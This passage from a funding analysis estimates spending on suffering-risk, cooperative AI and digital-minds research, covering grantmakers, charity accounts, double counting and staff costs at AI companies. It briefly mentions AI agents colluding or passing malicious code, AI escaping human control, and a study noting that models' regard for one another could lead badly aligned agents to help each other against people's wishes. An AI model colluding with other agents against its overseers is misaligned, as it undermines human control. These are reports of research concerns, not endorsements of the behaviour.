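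A team with no interest in suffering risks could run the same experiments to make models behave as intended, which is ordinary alignment research. CLR runs them to reduce suffering risks and plans to concentrate on malevolent personas. That focus will make the content easier to class as suffering-risk research, because a powerful system disposed to hurt people is an obvious source of such risk.

The persona work could arguably also be counted as cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funded CLR's research on spite, which is similar, to find training methods that favour cooperative dispositions.

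CLR's other stream is on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise be. For example, two negotiating systems might agree that if talks fail, each will carry out a harmless substitute for its threat. If both take the substitute as seriously as the real threat, the bargaining goes as before but a breakdown does less damage. CLR considers such improvements among the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The content of this work is cooperative AI, and it would fit easily into the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that CAIF supports.

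CLR doesn't publish what each stream costs. Of the eight fellows in its summer 2026 programme, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broad questions of suffering-risk strategy. If its 2025 spending was divided the same way, the strictest content rule would count only the eighth spent on broad strategy questions, between $0.21 million and $0.25 million, as suffering-risk research. The field's total, which still includes the Center for Reducing Suffering and the CLR Fund, would then be $0.3 million to $0.6 million instead of $1.8 million to $2.3 million. Counting safe Pareto improvements as well would raise the total to between $0.5 million and $0.9 million.

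Fellows are a poor guide to staff costs, so these figures show only how far the rule could move the estimate. A broad count could raise the estimate by much more than the rule could lower it. Work to prevent AI systems from escaping human control might also prevent astronomical suffering, and a compiler who included all of it would count most of AI safety.

### Multi-agent safety and consciousness science

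The multi-agent safety funding call, worth up to $10 million, is difficult to classify because AI agents can harm people together without any failure of cooperation. One workable rule is to include projects that study whether agents with partly different goals reach outcomes that suit both the agents and the people affected. This would include a study of collusion in a simulated marketplace, but not a study of how to stop one agent from passing malicious code to another, which would count as security research.

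When choosing grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation also gives less priority to problems that several research groups are already racing to solve, because that work will probably happen without its support. This makes sense for a grantmaker but would be a bad rule for counting spending. Research that would have happened anyway is still part of the resources going to a problem, and leaving it out would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

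Consciousness science has the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Macquarie University's *Minds meet machines in new $1.2m Macquarie research hub* (2025), the Templeton World Charity Foundation is giving $797,000 over two years for research on minds "from bees to artificial intelligence". Adding the whole award to the low estimate of digital-minds spending in 2025, $575,000, would more than double it. But the grant began in September, so spreading it evenly over the two years puts only $133,000 in 2025. If one of the hub's four programmes were about AI and cost a quarter of the total, the 2025 figure would be $33,000. Classifying by the institution's mission would make it zero, because Macquarie is a general university.

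The EA Forum lists a May 2024 announcement of a $6 million endowment for New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. A 4 percent payout would provide $240,000 a year. The programme covers animals as well as AI, so counting the full amount as digital-minds spending would overstate that spending.

### Unrestricted grants

In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $207,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $155,000 from Dustin Moskovitz to CLR, both for "general support", which doesn't identify a research agenda. Classifying the money by CLR's mission puts all $362,000 under suffering risks. Classifying it by content, in the same proportions as the fellows, puts about $272,000 under personas and about $45,000 under each of the other two subjects.

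Sorting grants by payee can also put them in the wrong category. The same list includes $121,000 for the Centre for AI Security and Access, paid to the charity Rethink Priorities. A compiler who knew Rethink Priorities for its work on AI consciousness could mistakenly count the grant as digital-minds spending.

Even a restricted grant may not increase spending on its stated subject. Suppose an organisation plans to spend $300,000 of its unrestricted money on digital minds, and a donor then gives it $300,000 for that purpose. The organisation can use the donor's money for the planned work and move its own to animal welfare. The total of grants labelled for digital minds rises by $300,000, but spending on digital minds stays the same. For organisations with several programmes, spending by programme is therefore better evidence than the wording of grants.

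### Does digital-minds research belong to AI safety?

AI safety usually refers to work on harm from AI systems, while digital-minds research is mostly about harm people might do to them. The two can conflict, because a safety researcher may want to deceive a model in a test or retrain it against its existing goals, and either could wrong the model if it had moral status.

A compiler who keeps to the usual definition of AI safety should exclude digital-minds research, apart from projects that also aim to make AI systems safer. The two fields share some donors and methods, but that doesn't make one part of the other. For example, Manifund lists AI welfare among Macroscopic's interests within AI safety, and a reliable test of whether models report their internal states accurately could help researchers look for both suffering and deception.

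In that case a percentage comparing the two is a ratio, not a share. If *D* is digital-minds spending and *S* is AI safety spending without it, then:

share = *D* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

ratio = *D* ÷ *S*

With the high 2025 estimate of $6.25 million for *D* and a combined total of $566 million, digital minds' share of the total is 1.10 percent and its ratio to the rest is 1.12 percent. The difference is negligible at this size but would matter if digital-minds spending grew, since only the ratio can exceed 100 percent. The published $566 million fits neither formula exactly, because it includes some digital-minds spending but not necessarily all of it.

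### Following one dollar

Regranting can make the same money appear several times. Suppose Macroscopic gives CAIF one dollar. Grants made up about 59 percent of CAIF's spending in 2024, so at that rate it passes 59 cents to a university laboratory and spends 41 cents on its own staff, events and administration. The laboratory uses the 59 cents to pay a doctoral student.

All of this costs one dollar. A compiler who adds Macroscopic's grant to CAIF's gets $1.59, and adding the laboratory's spending as well makes $2.18. Leaving CAIF out and counting only the laboratory gives 59 cents, which is too low. The correct method is to add up every organisation's expenditure and subtract the grants they made to one another:

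$1.00 (CAIF) + $0.59 (laboratory) − $0.59 (grant between them) = $1.00

According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and $3 million directly to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, which also has $500,000 from CAIF. If the laboratory's two grants were separate and CAIF's came out of Macroscopic's money, Macroscopic committed $18 million in total. A spreadsheet that listed both commitments, CAIF's grant and the laboratory's $3.5 million in receipts would total $22 million because it would count some of the money more than once.

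Checking for duplicates within each calendar year can miss the overlap, because the entries can fall in different years.

Money can also change agenda as it passes between organizations. CAIF's grant to CLR for research on spite, for example, moves from cooperative AI to suffering risk when an estimate counts CLR by mission. Money may also pass through the CLR Fund, where the Center on Long-Term Risk pools donations before granting them, so an outsider can't match a particular donor to a particular grant. The fund doesn't make grants to CLR itself, so donations to the fund don't return to CLR as grants from it.

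### How much of Macroscopic's money counts

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025, or 5.3 percent of the $566 million total. If the $30 million figure is right, Macroscopic gave the three agendas at most that much that year, but their total funding could be higher because other donors support them too.

Macroscopic's true contribution to the AI safety total must be smaller than $30 million. Manifund intends its table to include only AI safety grants from donors with several causes, but it takes the $30 million from the EA Forum entry, where it is the figure for all of Macroscopic's grantmaking. The AI safety total may therefore include money for animal welfare or for work on fanatical ideologies.

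Macroscopic's grants have no published breakdown by cause, so removing the unrelated ones takes some guesswork. Manifund estimates that 11 of the 17 staff listed in November 2026 work on AI safety, including AI welfare and cooperation. Counting the same share of the 2025 money gives $19.4 million.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a past grantee, studies AI regulation, which is outside the three agendas. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists $5.1 million in expenses but doesn't break down funding by donor. Subtracting all $5.1 million probably removes too much, since LawAI describes its donors as diverse. But it could remove too little if Macroscopic awarded a large multi-year grant in 2025.

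| Macroscopic money counted in 2025 | $ million | Percentage of $566 million |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | 30.0 | 5.3 |
| AI causes only, in proportion to staff | 19.4 | 3.4 |
| The same, minus all of LawAI's expenses | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| CAIF's expected instalment and one-fifth of the Carnegie Mellon commitment | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The last row includes only money that a compiler can trace to published commitments, and the timing of that money is still an estimate. The total is too low because Macroscopic also funds CLR and digital-minds groups. Adding all of CLR's planned income for 2025, about $2.6 million, would raise it to $6.2 million, or 1.1 percent. It is harder to set an upper limit on the digital-minds grants without the Digital Sentience Consortium's total. But the known recipients in the three fields are so small that they could have absorbed most of the $30 million only as multi-year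 awards.

Proportions from earlier years are not a reliable guide to how Macroscopic divided its 2025 grants. Granted AI puts Macroscopic's grants at about $10 million in 2024, and CAIF's instalment that year was $3.0 million, or 30 percent. Applying that percentage to 2025 would give CAIF $9 million, three times its expected instalment, so most of the growth in Macroscopic's giving must have gone to other recipients.

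For 2026, Macroscopic's $100 million ceiling is 5.4 percent of the $1.85 billion forecast, almost the same share as in 2025. But Macroscopic says the $100 million covers investments as well as grants, and it has previously invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Buying shares in an AI company is different from paying for research, even if the investor hopes both will do good.

### Two attempts to sort real grants

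Trace, Manifund's grant database, sorts individual grants by cause. AI assigned most of the labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. *Announcing Trace* gives a breakdown by cause area but no totals for suffering risk, cooperative AI or digital minds. Anyone can download the grants and re-sort them, so Trace is more useful as source data than as a finished estimate.

A small error rate could badly distort the total for a small field. Suppose that $35 million of the $3.5 billion in Trace was for digital minds, and that the software found all of it but also mislabelled 1 percent of the remaining money as digital-minds funding. This would add almost $35 million, nearly doubling the total. The same 1 percent error would hardly affect the figure for AI safety. Anyone using Trace to estimate spending on one of the three agendas should therefore read every grant that the software assigns to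 it, starting with the largest.

Even accurate software has trouble classifying grants for general support. The database may contain little more than the names of the donor and recipient, so a method meant to sort individual grants has to sort these by the recipient's usual mission.

The study of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants assigned each recipient organisation one or two causes, based on its work over the previous two years. The minimum estimate for a cause counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it. The maximum added the full grant to every organisation that had it as one of two causes, and the best guess was the midpoint.

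The study's figure for AI varied little with classification, from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Its figure for catastrophic risks other than AI and biological threats ranged from $30,000 to $292,000, almost a factor of ten. Estimates for suffering-risk, cooperative AI and digital-minds research would probably vary more like those for the smaller category. The study doesn't show these three agendas separately, because its categories were AI, biological risks, other catastrophic risks and a mixed remainder.

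Its method could be extended to them, but the result would depend on which causes the compiler assigned to each organisation. If CLR's only cause were suffering risk, the minimum and maximum for the fund's 2026 grant would both be $362,000. If CLR had alignment as a second cause, the minimum would be zero and the midpoint $181,000.

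## Undisclosed donors and unpublished grants

Funders leave some grants off their public lists, and many recipients don't name their donors, so a total added up from disclosed grants can be much too low. These gaps have little effect on most of the estimates for the three agendas, which come mainly from recipients' accounts, budgets and staff numbers.

### What can be missing

Donors may be unnamed, grants may be unpublished or published without an amount, and entries may appear late or have their dates changed.

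| Missing information | Effect on a funder-side count | Effect on a recipient-side count |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's name | None, if the amount is public | None |
| Whole grant | Too low | None, if the recipient publishes accounts |
| Amount of a published grant | Too low, if the compiler enters zero | None, if the recipient publishes accounts |
| Entry that appears late | Too low until it appears | None |
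| Entry that changes date | One year falls and another rises | None |

When a donor is anonymous, usually only the source of the money is undisclosed. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders included two anonymous donors, giving at least $3 million and $2 million. By November its website no longer mentioned these donors, according to Manifund, but the site still gave an expected total of about $45 million for the round.

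Missing amounts are harder to handle. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project publishes its total and the names of its backers, but not how much each gave. The total is therefore reliable, but a list of Schmidt Sciences' giving that year would lack the amount it gave to the project.

Sometimes the recipients want privacy. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers eleven months of the fund's grants. Twenty-five recipients, who received $790,251 in total, asked not to be named, and the report's table lists their grants anonymously. Another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked for no public report at all. Adding up the individual grants would miss this $529,819, but the fund published the sum, so it can be added back.

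Late entries mostly affect the current year. The Future of Life Institute published its list of 2025 grants in July 2026. Seven first-quarter grants added to the Long-Term Future Fund's public database in the second half of October 2026 raised its total for the year from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. Even then, the payout chart on the fund's own site showed $1.52 million.

### Coefficient Giving's database

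The best-documented gaps are in the records of the largest donor, Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, but as of 1 November Manifund could not find the grant in the public database. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing were also missing. Coefficient Giving's two fund lists then showed $287 million for 2026. Adding the three missing grants raises the figure to at least $527 million, an increase of 84 percent.

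Coefficient Giving announced all three grants itself and may add them to the database later. A compiler can find such grants by reading the donor's announcements. Grants that are neither announced nor listed are a bigger problem, and Manifund does not know their total value.

Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, but the list for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund shows $324.3 million. Manifund treats the $26.7 million difference as evidence that the database is incomplete. This is weaker evidence than the missing $160 million grant, because the two figures may not cover the same work. Some of the fieldbuilding money may have come from the separate fund for global catastrophic risks, which has its own list, so less than $26.7 million may be missing, or perhaps nothing. More is missing if the AI fund also paid for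 policy work that the $351 million excludes.

The global catastrophic risks fund's 2025 total dropped by $12 million either because Coefficient Giving moved grants to another year or because it moved them to another fund. The first would leave Coefficient Giving's all-time total unchanged. The second would also leave its 2025 total unchanged, but could change the amount that a compiler attributes to AI. Only someone who had saved both versions of the list could tell which happened. The $12 million is about 3 percent of the $409 million on the two lists for 2025, but nearly twice the high estimate of spending on all digital-minds research that year.

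### Longview and Macroscopic

Longview Philanthropy has a private fund for digital-minds research, which it has called both the Digital Minds Fund and the Digital Sentience Fund. Donors need to give more than $100,000 to take part. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to these donors instead of publishing them. By November 2026 the digital-minds fund no longer had a working web page.

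Longview disclosed much more about its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, and an annual report described its six grants. But that income was at most 2 percent of the more than $75 million Longview directed across all causes that year. Longview is now closing the fund.

Counting digital-minds research from the funders' side could therefore miss most of the private fund's grants. The high estimate for 2025 is based on staff numbers, so it should already include the researchers those grants pay for. A published total for the fund would help test the weakest part of that estimate, the $4.4 million assigned to organisations and researchers without public accounts.

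Macroscopic's total for 2025, about $30 million, is public, but details of its individual grants are incomplete. The EA Forum entry also names some past recipients, but without amounts. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) uses a grants page from Macroscopic as one of its sources, so some individual grants are evidently public. Manifund's bulletin doesn't give the number of grants in 2025, only a size range of $100,000 to $15 million, so the $30 million could be anywhere from 2 to 300 grants. The missing detail doesn't bias Macroscopic's total, but it makes the total hard to divide among the three agendas.

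### CLR's donors

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says that its money comes from individual donors as well as the institutions it names, but it publishes no amounts for either. One of those institutions, Community Foundation Ireland, mainly manages donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity that holds it and makes grants according to the donor's wishes. Naming the foundation therefore doesn't reveal who chose to support CLR.

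Community Foundation Ireland's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) doesn't show whether CLR received a grant that year. It divides €24.3 million among about 20 themes, such as poverty and mental health, but none of them is AI. It doesn't mention CLR or list all 1,798 grants.

CLR's 2024 accounts list £172,252 of "donations" separately from £2,093,892 of "grants". The donations figure does not include everything individuals gave, because the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) also passed on gifts it had collected for CLR. Some of those gifts may have been made in earlier years.

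The Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) accounts also show how much CLR received from related parties, meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity, such as a trustee or a body that a trustee controls. The table combines figures from the 2023 and 2024 accounts.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations and grants received (£) | 3,375,025 | 3,031,864 | 2,266,144 |
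| From related parties (£) | 2,731,439 | 1,631,234 | 471,584 |
| Share from related parties | 81% | 54% | 21% |

CLR does not name the related parties. Macroscopic was probably one of them for at least part of the period, because CLR describes the two organisations as affiliated and because Macroscopic co-founder Ruairí Donnelly chaired CLR's board until July 2023. EAF, which used to run CLR, may have been another.

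The share may have fallen because the charity became less dependent on insiders, or because a donor stopped counting as a related party without giving any less, for example after leaving the board. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the law makes public

Charities like CLR in England and Wales must file annual accounts within ten months of the end of their financial year, and the regulator publishes them online. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-term Risk* page lists income by type, expenditure, trustees, the number of employees and how many earned over £60,000. CLR filed its 2024 accounts on 31 October 2025, just within the deadline. Charities don't normally have to name their donors. They must disclose transactions with related parties, but they can usually report unconditional donations from those parties as a combined total, which is why CLR's accounts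 give one.

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read. A public charity, which raises money from many sources, generally reports its larger donors to the tax authority, but the public copy omits their names. Eleos AI's return therefore shows that it raised $762,000 in 2024, but not who gave the money. A private foundation, which usually has one main donor, must disclose its large donors and list the recipient and amount of each grant.

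Donors can legally avoid that list. A donor who uses an American donor-advised fund does not appear in the public record of the grant, because the charity that manages the fund reports the grant as its own. People who give directly or through an ordinary company publish no list of grants.

Swiss rules require less disclosure. A charitable foundation normally submits its accounts to a supervisory authority, which does not publish them, and nonprofits generally do not have to publish their donors or grants. Most of what Macroscopic publishes about its giving is therefore voluntary.

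Together, these rules allow a sum to become public without its source. If a Swiss nonprofit gives £500,000 to a British charity, the money appears in the charity's public income, but normally neither organisation has to say publicly that one paid the other.

### Subtracting named grants from income

A compiler can put an upper limit on the money from unidentified donors by starting with a recipient's income and subtracting every grant with a known source:

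unexplained income = donations and grants received − grants from named donors

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a good test because its trustees disclose how much its main donor paid. The income figures below come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*. The $3.0 million instalment from Macroscopic is converted at the average 2024 exchange rate.

| CAIF in 2024 | £ million |
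|---|---|
| Total income | 2.37 |
| Minus income from charitable activities, which is not a gift | 0.01 |
| Donations and grants received | 2.36 |
| Minus Macroscopic's instalment | 2.35 |
| **Unexplained income** | **0.01** |

The remainder is approximate. An instalment of "$3.0 million" could be anything from $2.95 million to $3.05 million, so unnamed donors might have given anywhere from nothing to nearly £0.06 million. If the pound was worth 3 percent more when CAIF recorded the money, the remainder would rise by about £0.07 million. Even with both errors at their largest, Macroscopic supplied about 95 percent of the donations, so a funder-side count that included its instalment would miss very little of CAIF's income.

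CLR's accounts alone leave a much larger gap, because they don't give an amount for any named donor. The upper limit on unexplained income for 2024 is therefore the full £2.27 million of donations and grants. Each grant to CLR on a funder's public list lowers that limit. If such grants totalled £1.0 million, an invented figure, £1.27 million would remain unexplained.

Unnamed donors who are not related parties of CLR gave between £0.79 million and £1.27 million. The range is wide because related parties, who gave £0.47 million, may have made some of the grants already found. The lower figure assumes no overlap and subtracts the full £0.47 million. The higher figure assumes that all the related-party money is among the grants already found, and so has already been subtracted.

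The method works only if the funder and recipient record the money in the same year. If CLR recorded a two-year grant in full but the funder listed only the first payment, the second would look like money from an unknown donor. Intermediaries can also cause errors. A gift that reached CLR through EAF may appear on both the original donor's list and EAF's, and subtracting it twice would make the unexplained income too small. A negative result shows that an error of this kind has occurred.

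### Reasons for privacy and its costs

Longview Philanthropy says private reporting lets its funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". A fund can more easily make a grant that will probably fail if nobody outside the fund will judge it afterwards, and some security or policy work would be less effective if opponents knew about it. Donors may also want to avoid public criticism or many requests for money. Community Foundation Ireland counts public scrutiny of its donor relationships and grant decisions among its main risks.

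Publishing a grant can also cause trouble for the funder. In October 2026, three days after announcing its recommendations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one because it objected to the recipient's public statements. The recipient no longer appears on the fund's list, so the list may now omit an earlier grant that the fund had already paid.

Secrecy harms other donors mainly by hiding how much money a field already receives. Someone who thinks nobody funds a project may pay for work that a private fund would have supported anyway. Outsiders also have to judge a fund by what they expect it to do. In the comments on Longview's post, one reader declined to endorse the Digital Sentience Fund, expecting it to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused recruitment, but stressed that this view was weakly held. The fund's manager replied that its goal was to make the long-term future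 go well. A list of grants would have given both of them better evidence.

Anonymity also makes conflicts of interest harder to check. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would by default give away their shares in AI companies, so that they would have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Readers can assess that promise because they know who the donors are, but they can't check whether an anonymous donor owns shares in an AI company.

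Compilers guess the missing figures. Manifund labels its guesses, jokingly calling them "made-up statistics", but the label can be lost when someone copies the number into another table.

Funders could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing totals for the grants they keep private. The Long-Term Future Fund left 13 grants out of its public reports but disclosed their number and value. If Longview published a yearly total for its digital-minds grants, outsiders could check the estimate for the field without learning who received the money. They would still need the recipients' names to find grants that another funder had also counted.

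## Research paid for inside AI companies

AI companies pay some of their own employees to study whether models could suffer and how AI agents treat one another. Grant databases don't record this spending because it isn't grant money, and company accounts don't list it separately. For example, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows company-wide personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

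Outsiders therefore usually start from the number of staff:

annual cost = full-time equivalents × salary × overhead factor + computing

The overhead factor covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and the other costs of employing someone. If three full-time researchers each earn $200,000 a year and together use $100,000 of computing a year, an overhead factor of two brings the total to $1.3 million a year.

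### McAleese's estimate for 2023

McAleese applied this method to four companies in 2023 for an overview of AI safety funding. The estimate covers all their work on AI safety, not just the three agendas. McAleese took the employee numbers from LinkedIn and estimated the size of each safety team.

| Company | Employees | Safety team | Median salary ($ thousand) | Cost per person ($ thousand) | Total ($ million) |
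|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | 200 | 400 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | 290 | 600 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | 360 | 600 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture (a British startup) | 21 | 5–15 | 150 | 300 | 1.2–5.5 |

McAleese's combined estimate was about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That range is narrower than the $12 million to $73 million you would get by adding up the four teams' low ends and high ends, because the teams are unlikely to all be at the bottom or all at the top of their ranges.

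McAleese based the overhead factor of about two on nonprofits. Taxes and benefits typically add 30 percent to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, so McAleese chose a round number between them. The Anthropic row uses less than twice the $360,000 salary. Using $720,000 per person for a team of 25 would add $3 million. McAleese also thought the total was probably too low because companies use much more computing than nonprofits do.

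The estimate is now far out of date. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, 32 times the number in McAleese's table. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month, or $1.28 million a year, more than twice what McAleese allowed for salary and overheads together. If Anthropic's safety staff had only tripled from 25 to 75, they would cost $96 million a year at this rate, three times the 2023 total for all four companies.

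Much of this pay is in shares. Stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it made up at least 60 percent of personnel expenses in the later period. An estimate that doubles base salary can therefore miss a large part of the cost. The company-wide average is also flawed because it includes employees who do no research.

### Who works on model welfare

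Anthropic has the most visible programme. Kyle Fish is its head of model welfare, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in beSpacific's *They built the world's most powerful AI*. A 2025 job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare*, offered a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity, for a role in the newly formed programme. The work included testing how reliable models' self-reports are and finding ways for the company to make promises that a model could verify. The advertisement doesn't give the size of the team.

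Google DeepMind hired the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin from May 2026. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, Shevlin's brief covers machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task). Shevlin kept a part-time post at Cambridge and lists both jobs on a CV (Shevlin 2026), so adding up employers' staff lists would count Shevlin twice. If Shevlin works three days a week at Google DeepMind and splits that time equally among the three subjects, the company pays for 0.2 full-time equivalents of consciousness research. At McAleese's old rate for the company, that costs $80,000 a year.

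Other staff there also work on the subject. The Financial Times' *Top AI labs expand research into machine 'consciousness'* reports that the company is checking whether computer systems meet the criteria in scientific theories of human consciousness. A vacancy described in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* lists machine consciousness as one of six subjects, alongside economics, law and education. Counting the person hired as one full-time consciousness researcher could overstate the work sixfold.

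Counting the philosophers at AI companies is not a reliable way to estimate this spending. At least six work at each of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Від безробітних до затребуваних* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times article. At Google DeepMind, their work ranges from the ethics of self-driving vehicles to workshops for engineers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* lists four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, not counting Shevlin. A count of philosophers also leaves out people without philosophy degrees who study model welfare. In its advertisement, Anthropic asked for engineering experience and said that a background in philosophy could not replace it.

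Less is known about the other large companies. The Financial Times reports that Meta has also hired experts in psychology, ethics or philosophy, but doesn't say how many. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has referred to "hundreds of moral philosophers" in connection with the rules for ChatGPT, according to The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*. He was talking about how a product should behave towards people, so his remark can't be used to estimate OpenAI's spending on research into the moral status of AI.

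Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, opposes the idea of model welfare. He argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and that training them to think they might be would make them harder to control. A company with this view could still pay for relevant research, for example on how to stop models from appearing conscious. Whether to include such research depends on the definition, because it concerns how people should build and treat AI systems but assumes that these systems have no welfare to protect.

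### A worked example

This estimate is based on the assumption that the equivalent of four people work full time on model welfare at Anthropic. Two is a reasonable minimum, counting Fish and one person hired through the advertisement, while ten would allow for several more hires and help from other teams.

The central salary is $327,500, the middle of the advertised range. The high salary is $600,000, the middle of the range in *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), a newer Anthropic advertisement for a different research team. The overhead factors are McAleese's figure of two and the two nonprofits' ratios. Those ratios already include ordinary computing, so the computing line covers only large experiments, and its values are guesses.

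In the central case, the team costs:

4 × $327,500 × 2 + $500,000 = $3.12 million

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Total with low value ($ million) | Total with high value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Salary ($ thousand) | 315 | 327.5 | 600 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
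| Overhead factor | 1.6 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Computing ($ million) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The number of staff affects the estimate most, because staff, salary and overhead are multiplied together and staff has the widest range relative to its size, with a high value five times the low one. If Anthropic disclosed the size of the team, that would therefore improve the estimate more than exact salaries would. The estimate is $1.0 million with every input at its low value and $21.8 million with every input at its high value, but neither combination is likely.

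Based on two figures in Anthropic's filing, the cost could be higher than the central case. Four people at the company's average compensation cost would receive $5.1 million a year, mostly in shares, before overheads. Anthropic also spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is at least $3.4 million per employee per year. If the welfare team used a proportional share, its computing alone would cost $13.5 million a year. It probably uses much less, because interviewing a finished model costs little compared with training new models and serving customers, which presumably account for a large part of the company's bill.

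The smallest team in the table, with two people, would cost $1.8 million, three times the low estimate of all digital-minds spending in 2025. The high estimate for that year assumed 50 people at $125,000 each, some of whom may already be company employees. If four of them worked at Anthropic, the estimate should be corrected by raising their cost to $655,000 each and adding the computing, which increases the total from $6.25 million to $8.87 million. Adding the team's full cost of $3.12 million would count those four people twice.

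### Cooperative AI and suffering risk

Google DeepMind studies how AI agents interact. It helped create the MIT contest for cooperative agents and is one of the funders of the 2026 call on multi-agent safety. To estimate its internal spending, we would need to know how many staff are involved and what share of their work concerns cooperation. Even nine full-time researchers, at McAleese's 2023 rate of $400,000 each, would cost $3.6 million, as much as the high estimate of all other cooperative AI spending in 2025.

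Some company research belongs to two agendas. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five AI models act as if they care about the welfare of other models. For example, a model might support a subordinate agent that expresses distress, or build protections into an experiment it runs on other models. Across seven settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most regard, and it showed more towards models from its own family than towards others. The researchers note that such regard could help agents cooperate, but could also lead badly aligned agents to help each other against people's wishes.

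This study counts as cooperative AI research because it examines what makes agents help one another, and as digital-minds research because it bears on how models that might have welfare are treated. Two of the three researchers were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which Anthropic pays and mentors researchers for four months. If both spent the whole period on the study, their work came to 0.67 full-time equivalents. Someone compiling an estimate could split that equally between the two agendas or list it under both, but should count it only once in a combined total.

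No job advertisement or announced hire at these companies is described as suffering-risk work, so a narrow count would add nothing for that agenda. A broad count could include some of the welfare work. In a video announcing Anthropic's programme, Fish said that within decades there could be "trillions of human brain equivalents of AI computation running". If such systems could suffer, research on preventing it would also reduce suffering risk. The same researchers would then be counted under both suffering risk and digital minds.

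### Assessments, shared staff and computing

Anthropic publishes welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 fills eight pages, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter. Anthropic's researchers interviewed the model before its release and looked for behaviour that might matter to its welfare. They found that it sometimes alternated between two answers in apparent distress, and they linked this behaviour to patterns in the model's internal workings that suggested panic and frustration.

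The welfare team's salaries already cover the time it spends on an assessment like this, so adding a sum for each system card would count that time twice. Help from other teams is an extra cost. If two specialists in models' internal workings each spent a month on the assessment, they would add 0.17 full-time equivalents, or about $109,000 at the central rate.

Staff with mixed duties are harder to count. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the moral status of AI, moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. The Digital Minds Newsletter includes the hire in its account of the company's welfare work. But *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) describes the job as helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out its values. That document discusses Claude's moral status among many other subjects. Counting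 Carlsmith as a full-time welfare researcher would add $655,000 to the worked example, while counting a tenth of the job would add $65,500.

A similar question is how much of the engineering for released products to count as research. Anthropic has given some models a way to end distressing conversations. Working out when a model should have this option is research, but keeping the feature running for customers is an ordinary product cost.

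Someone compiling the estimate can value computing at what the company pays or at what an outsider would pay. The company's own cost fits the definition of expenditure used for charities. The market price is better for estimating what the same research would cost elsewhere. The choice can change the estimate a lot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a set of experiments would cost an outside laboratory $1 million at the prices Anthropic charges customers. If Anthropic's own cost were 40 percent of that price, it would have spent only $400,000.

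The company's own cost also varies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If an experiment requires renting extra capacity at short notice, the short-term price is the better measure. If the experiment runs on machines that would otherwise be idle, the extra cost is close to the price of the electricity.

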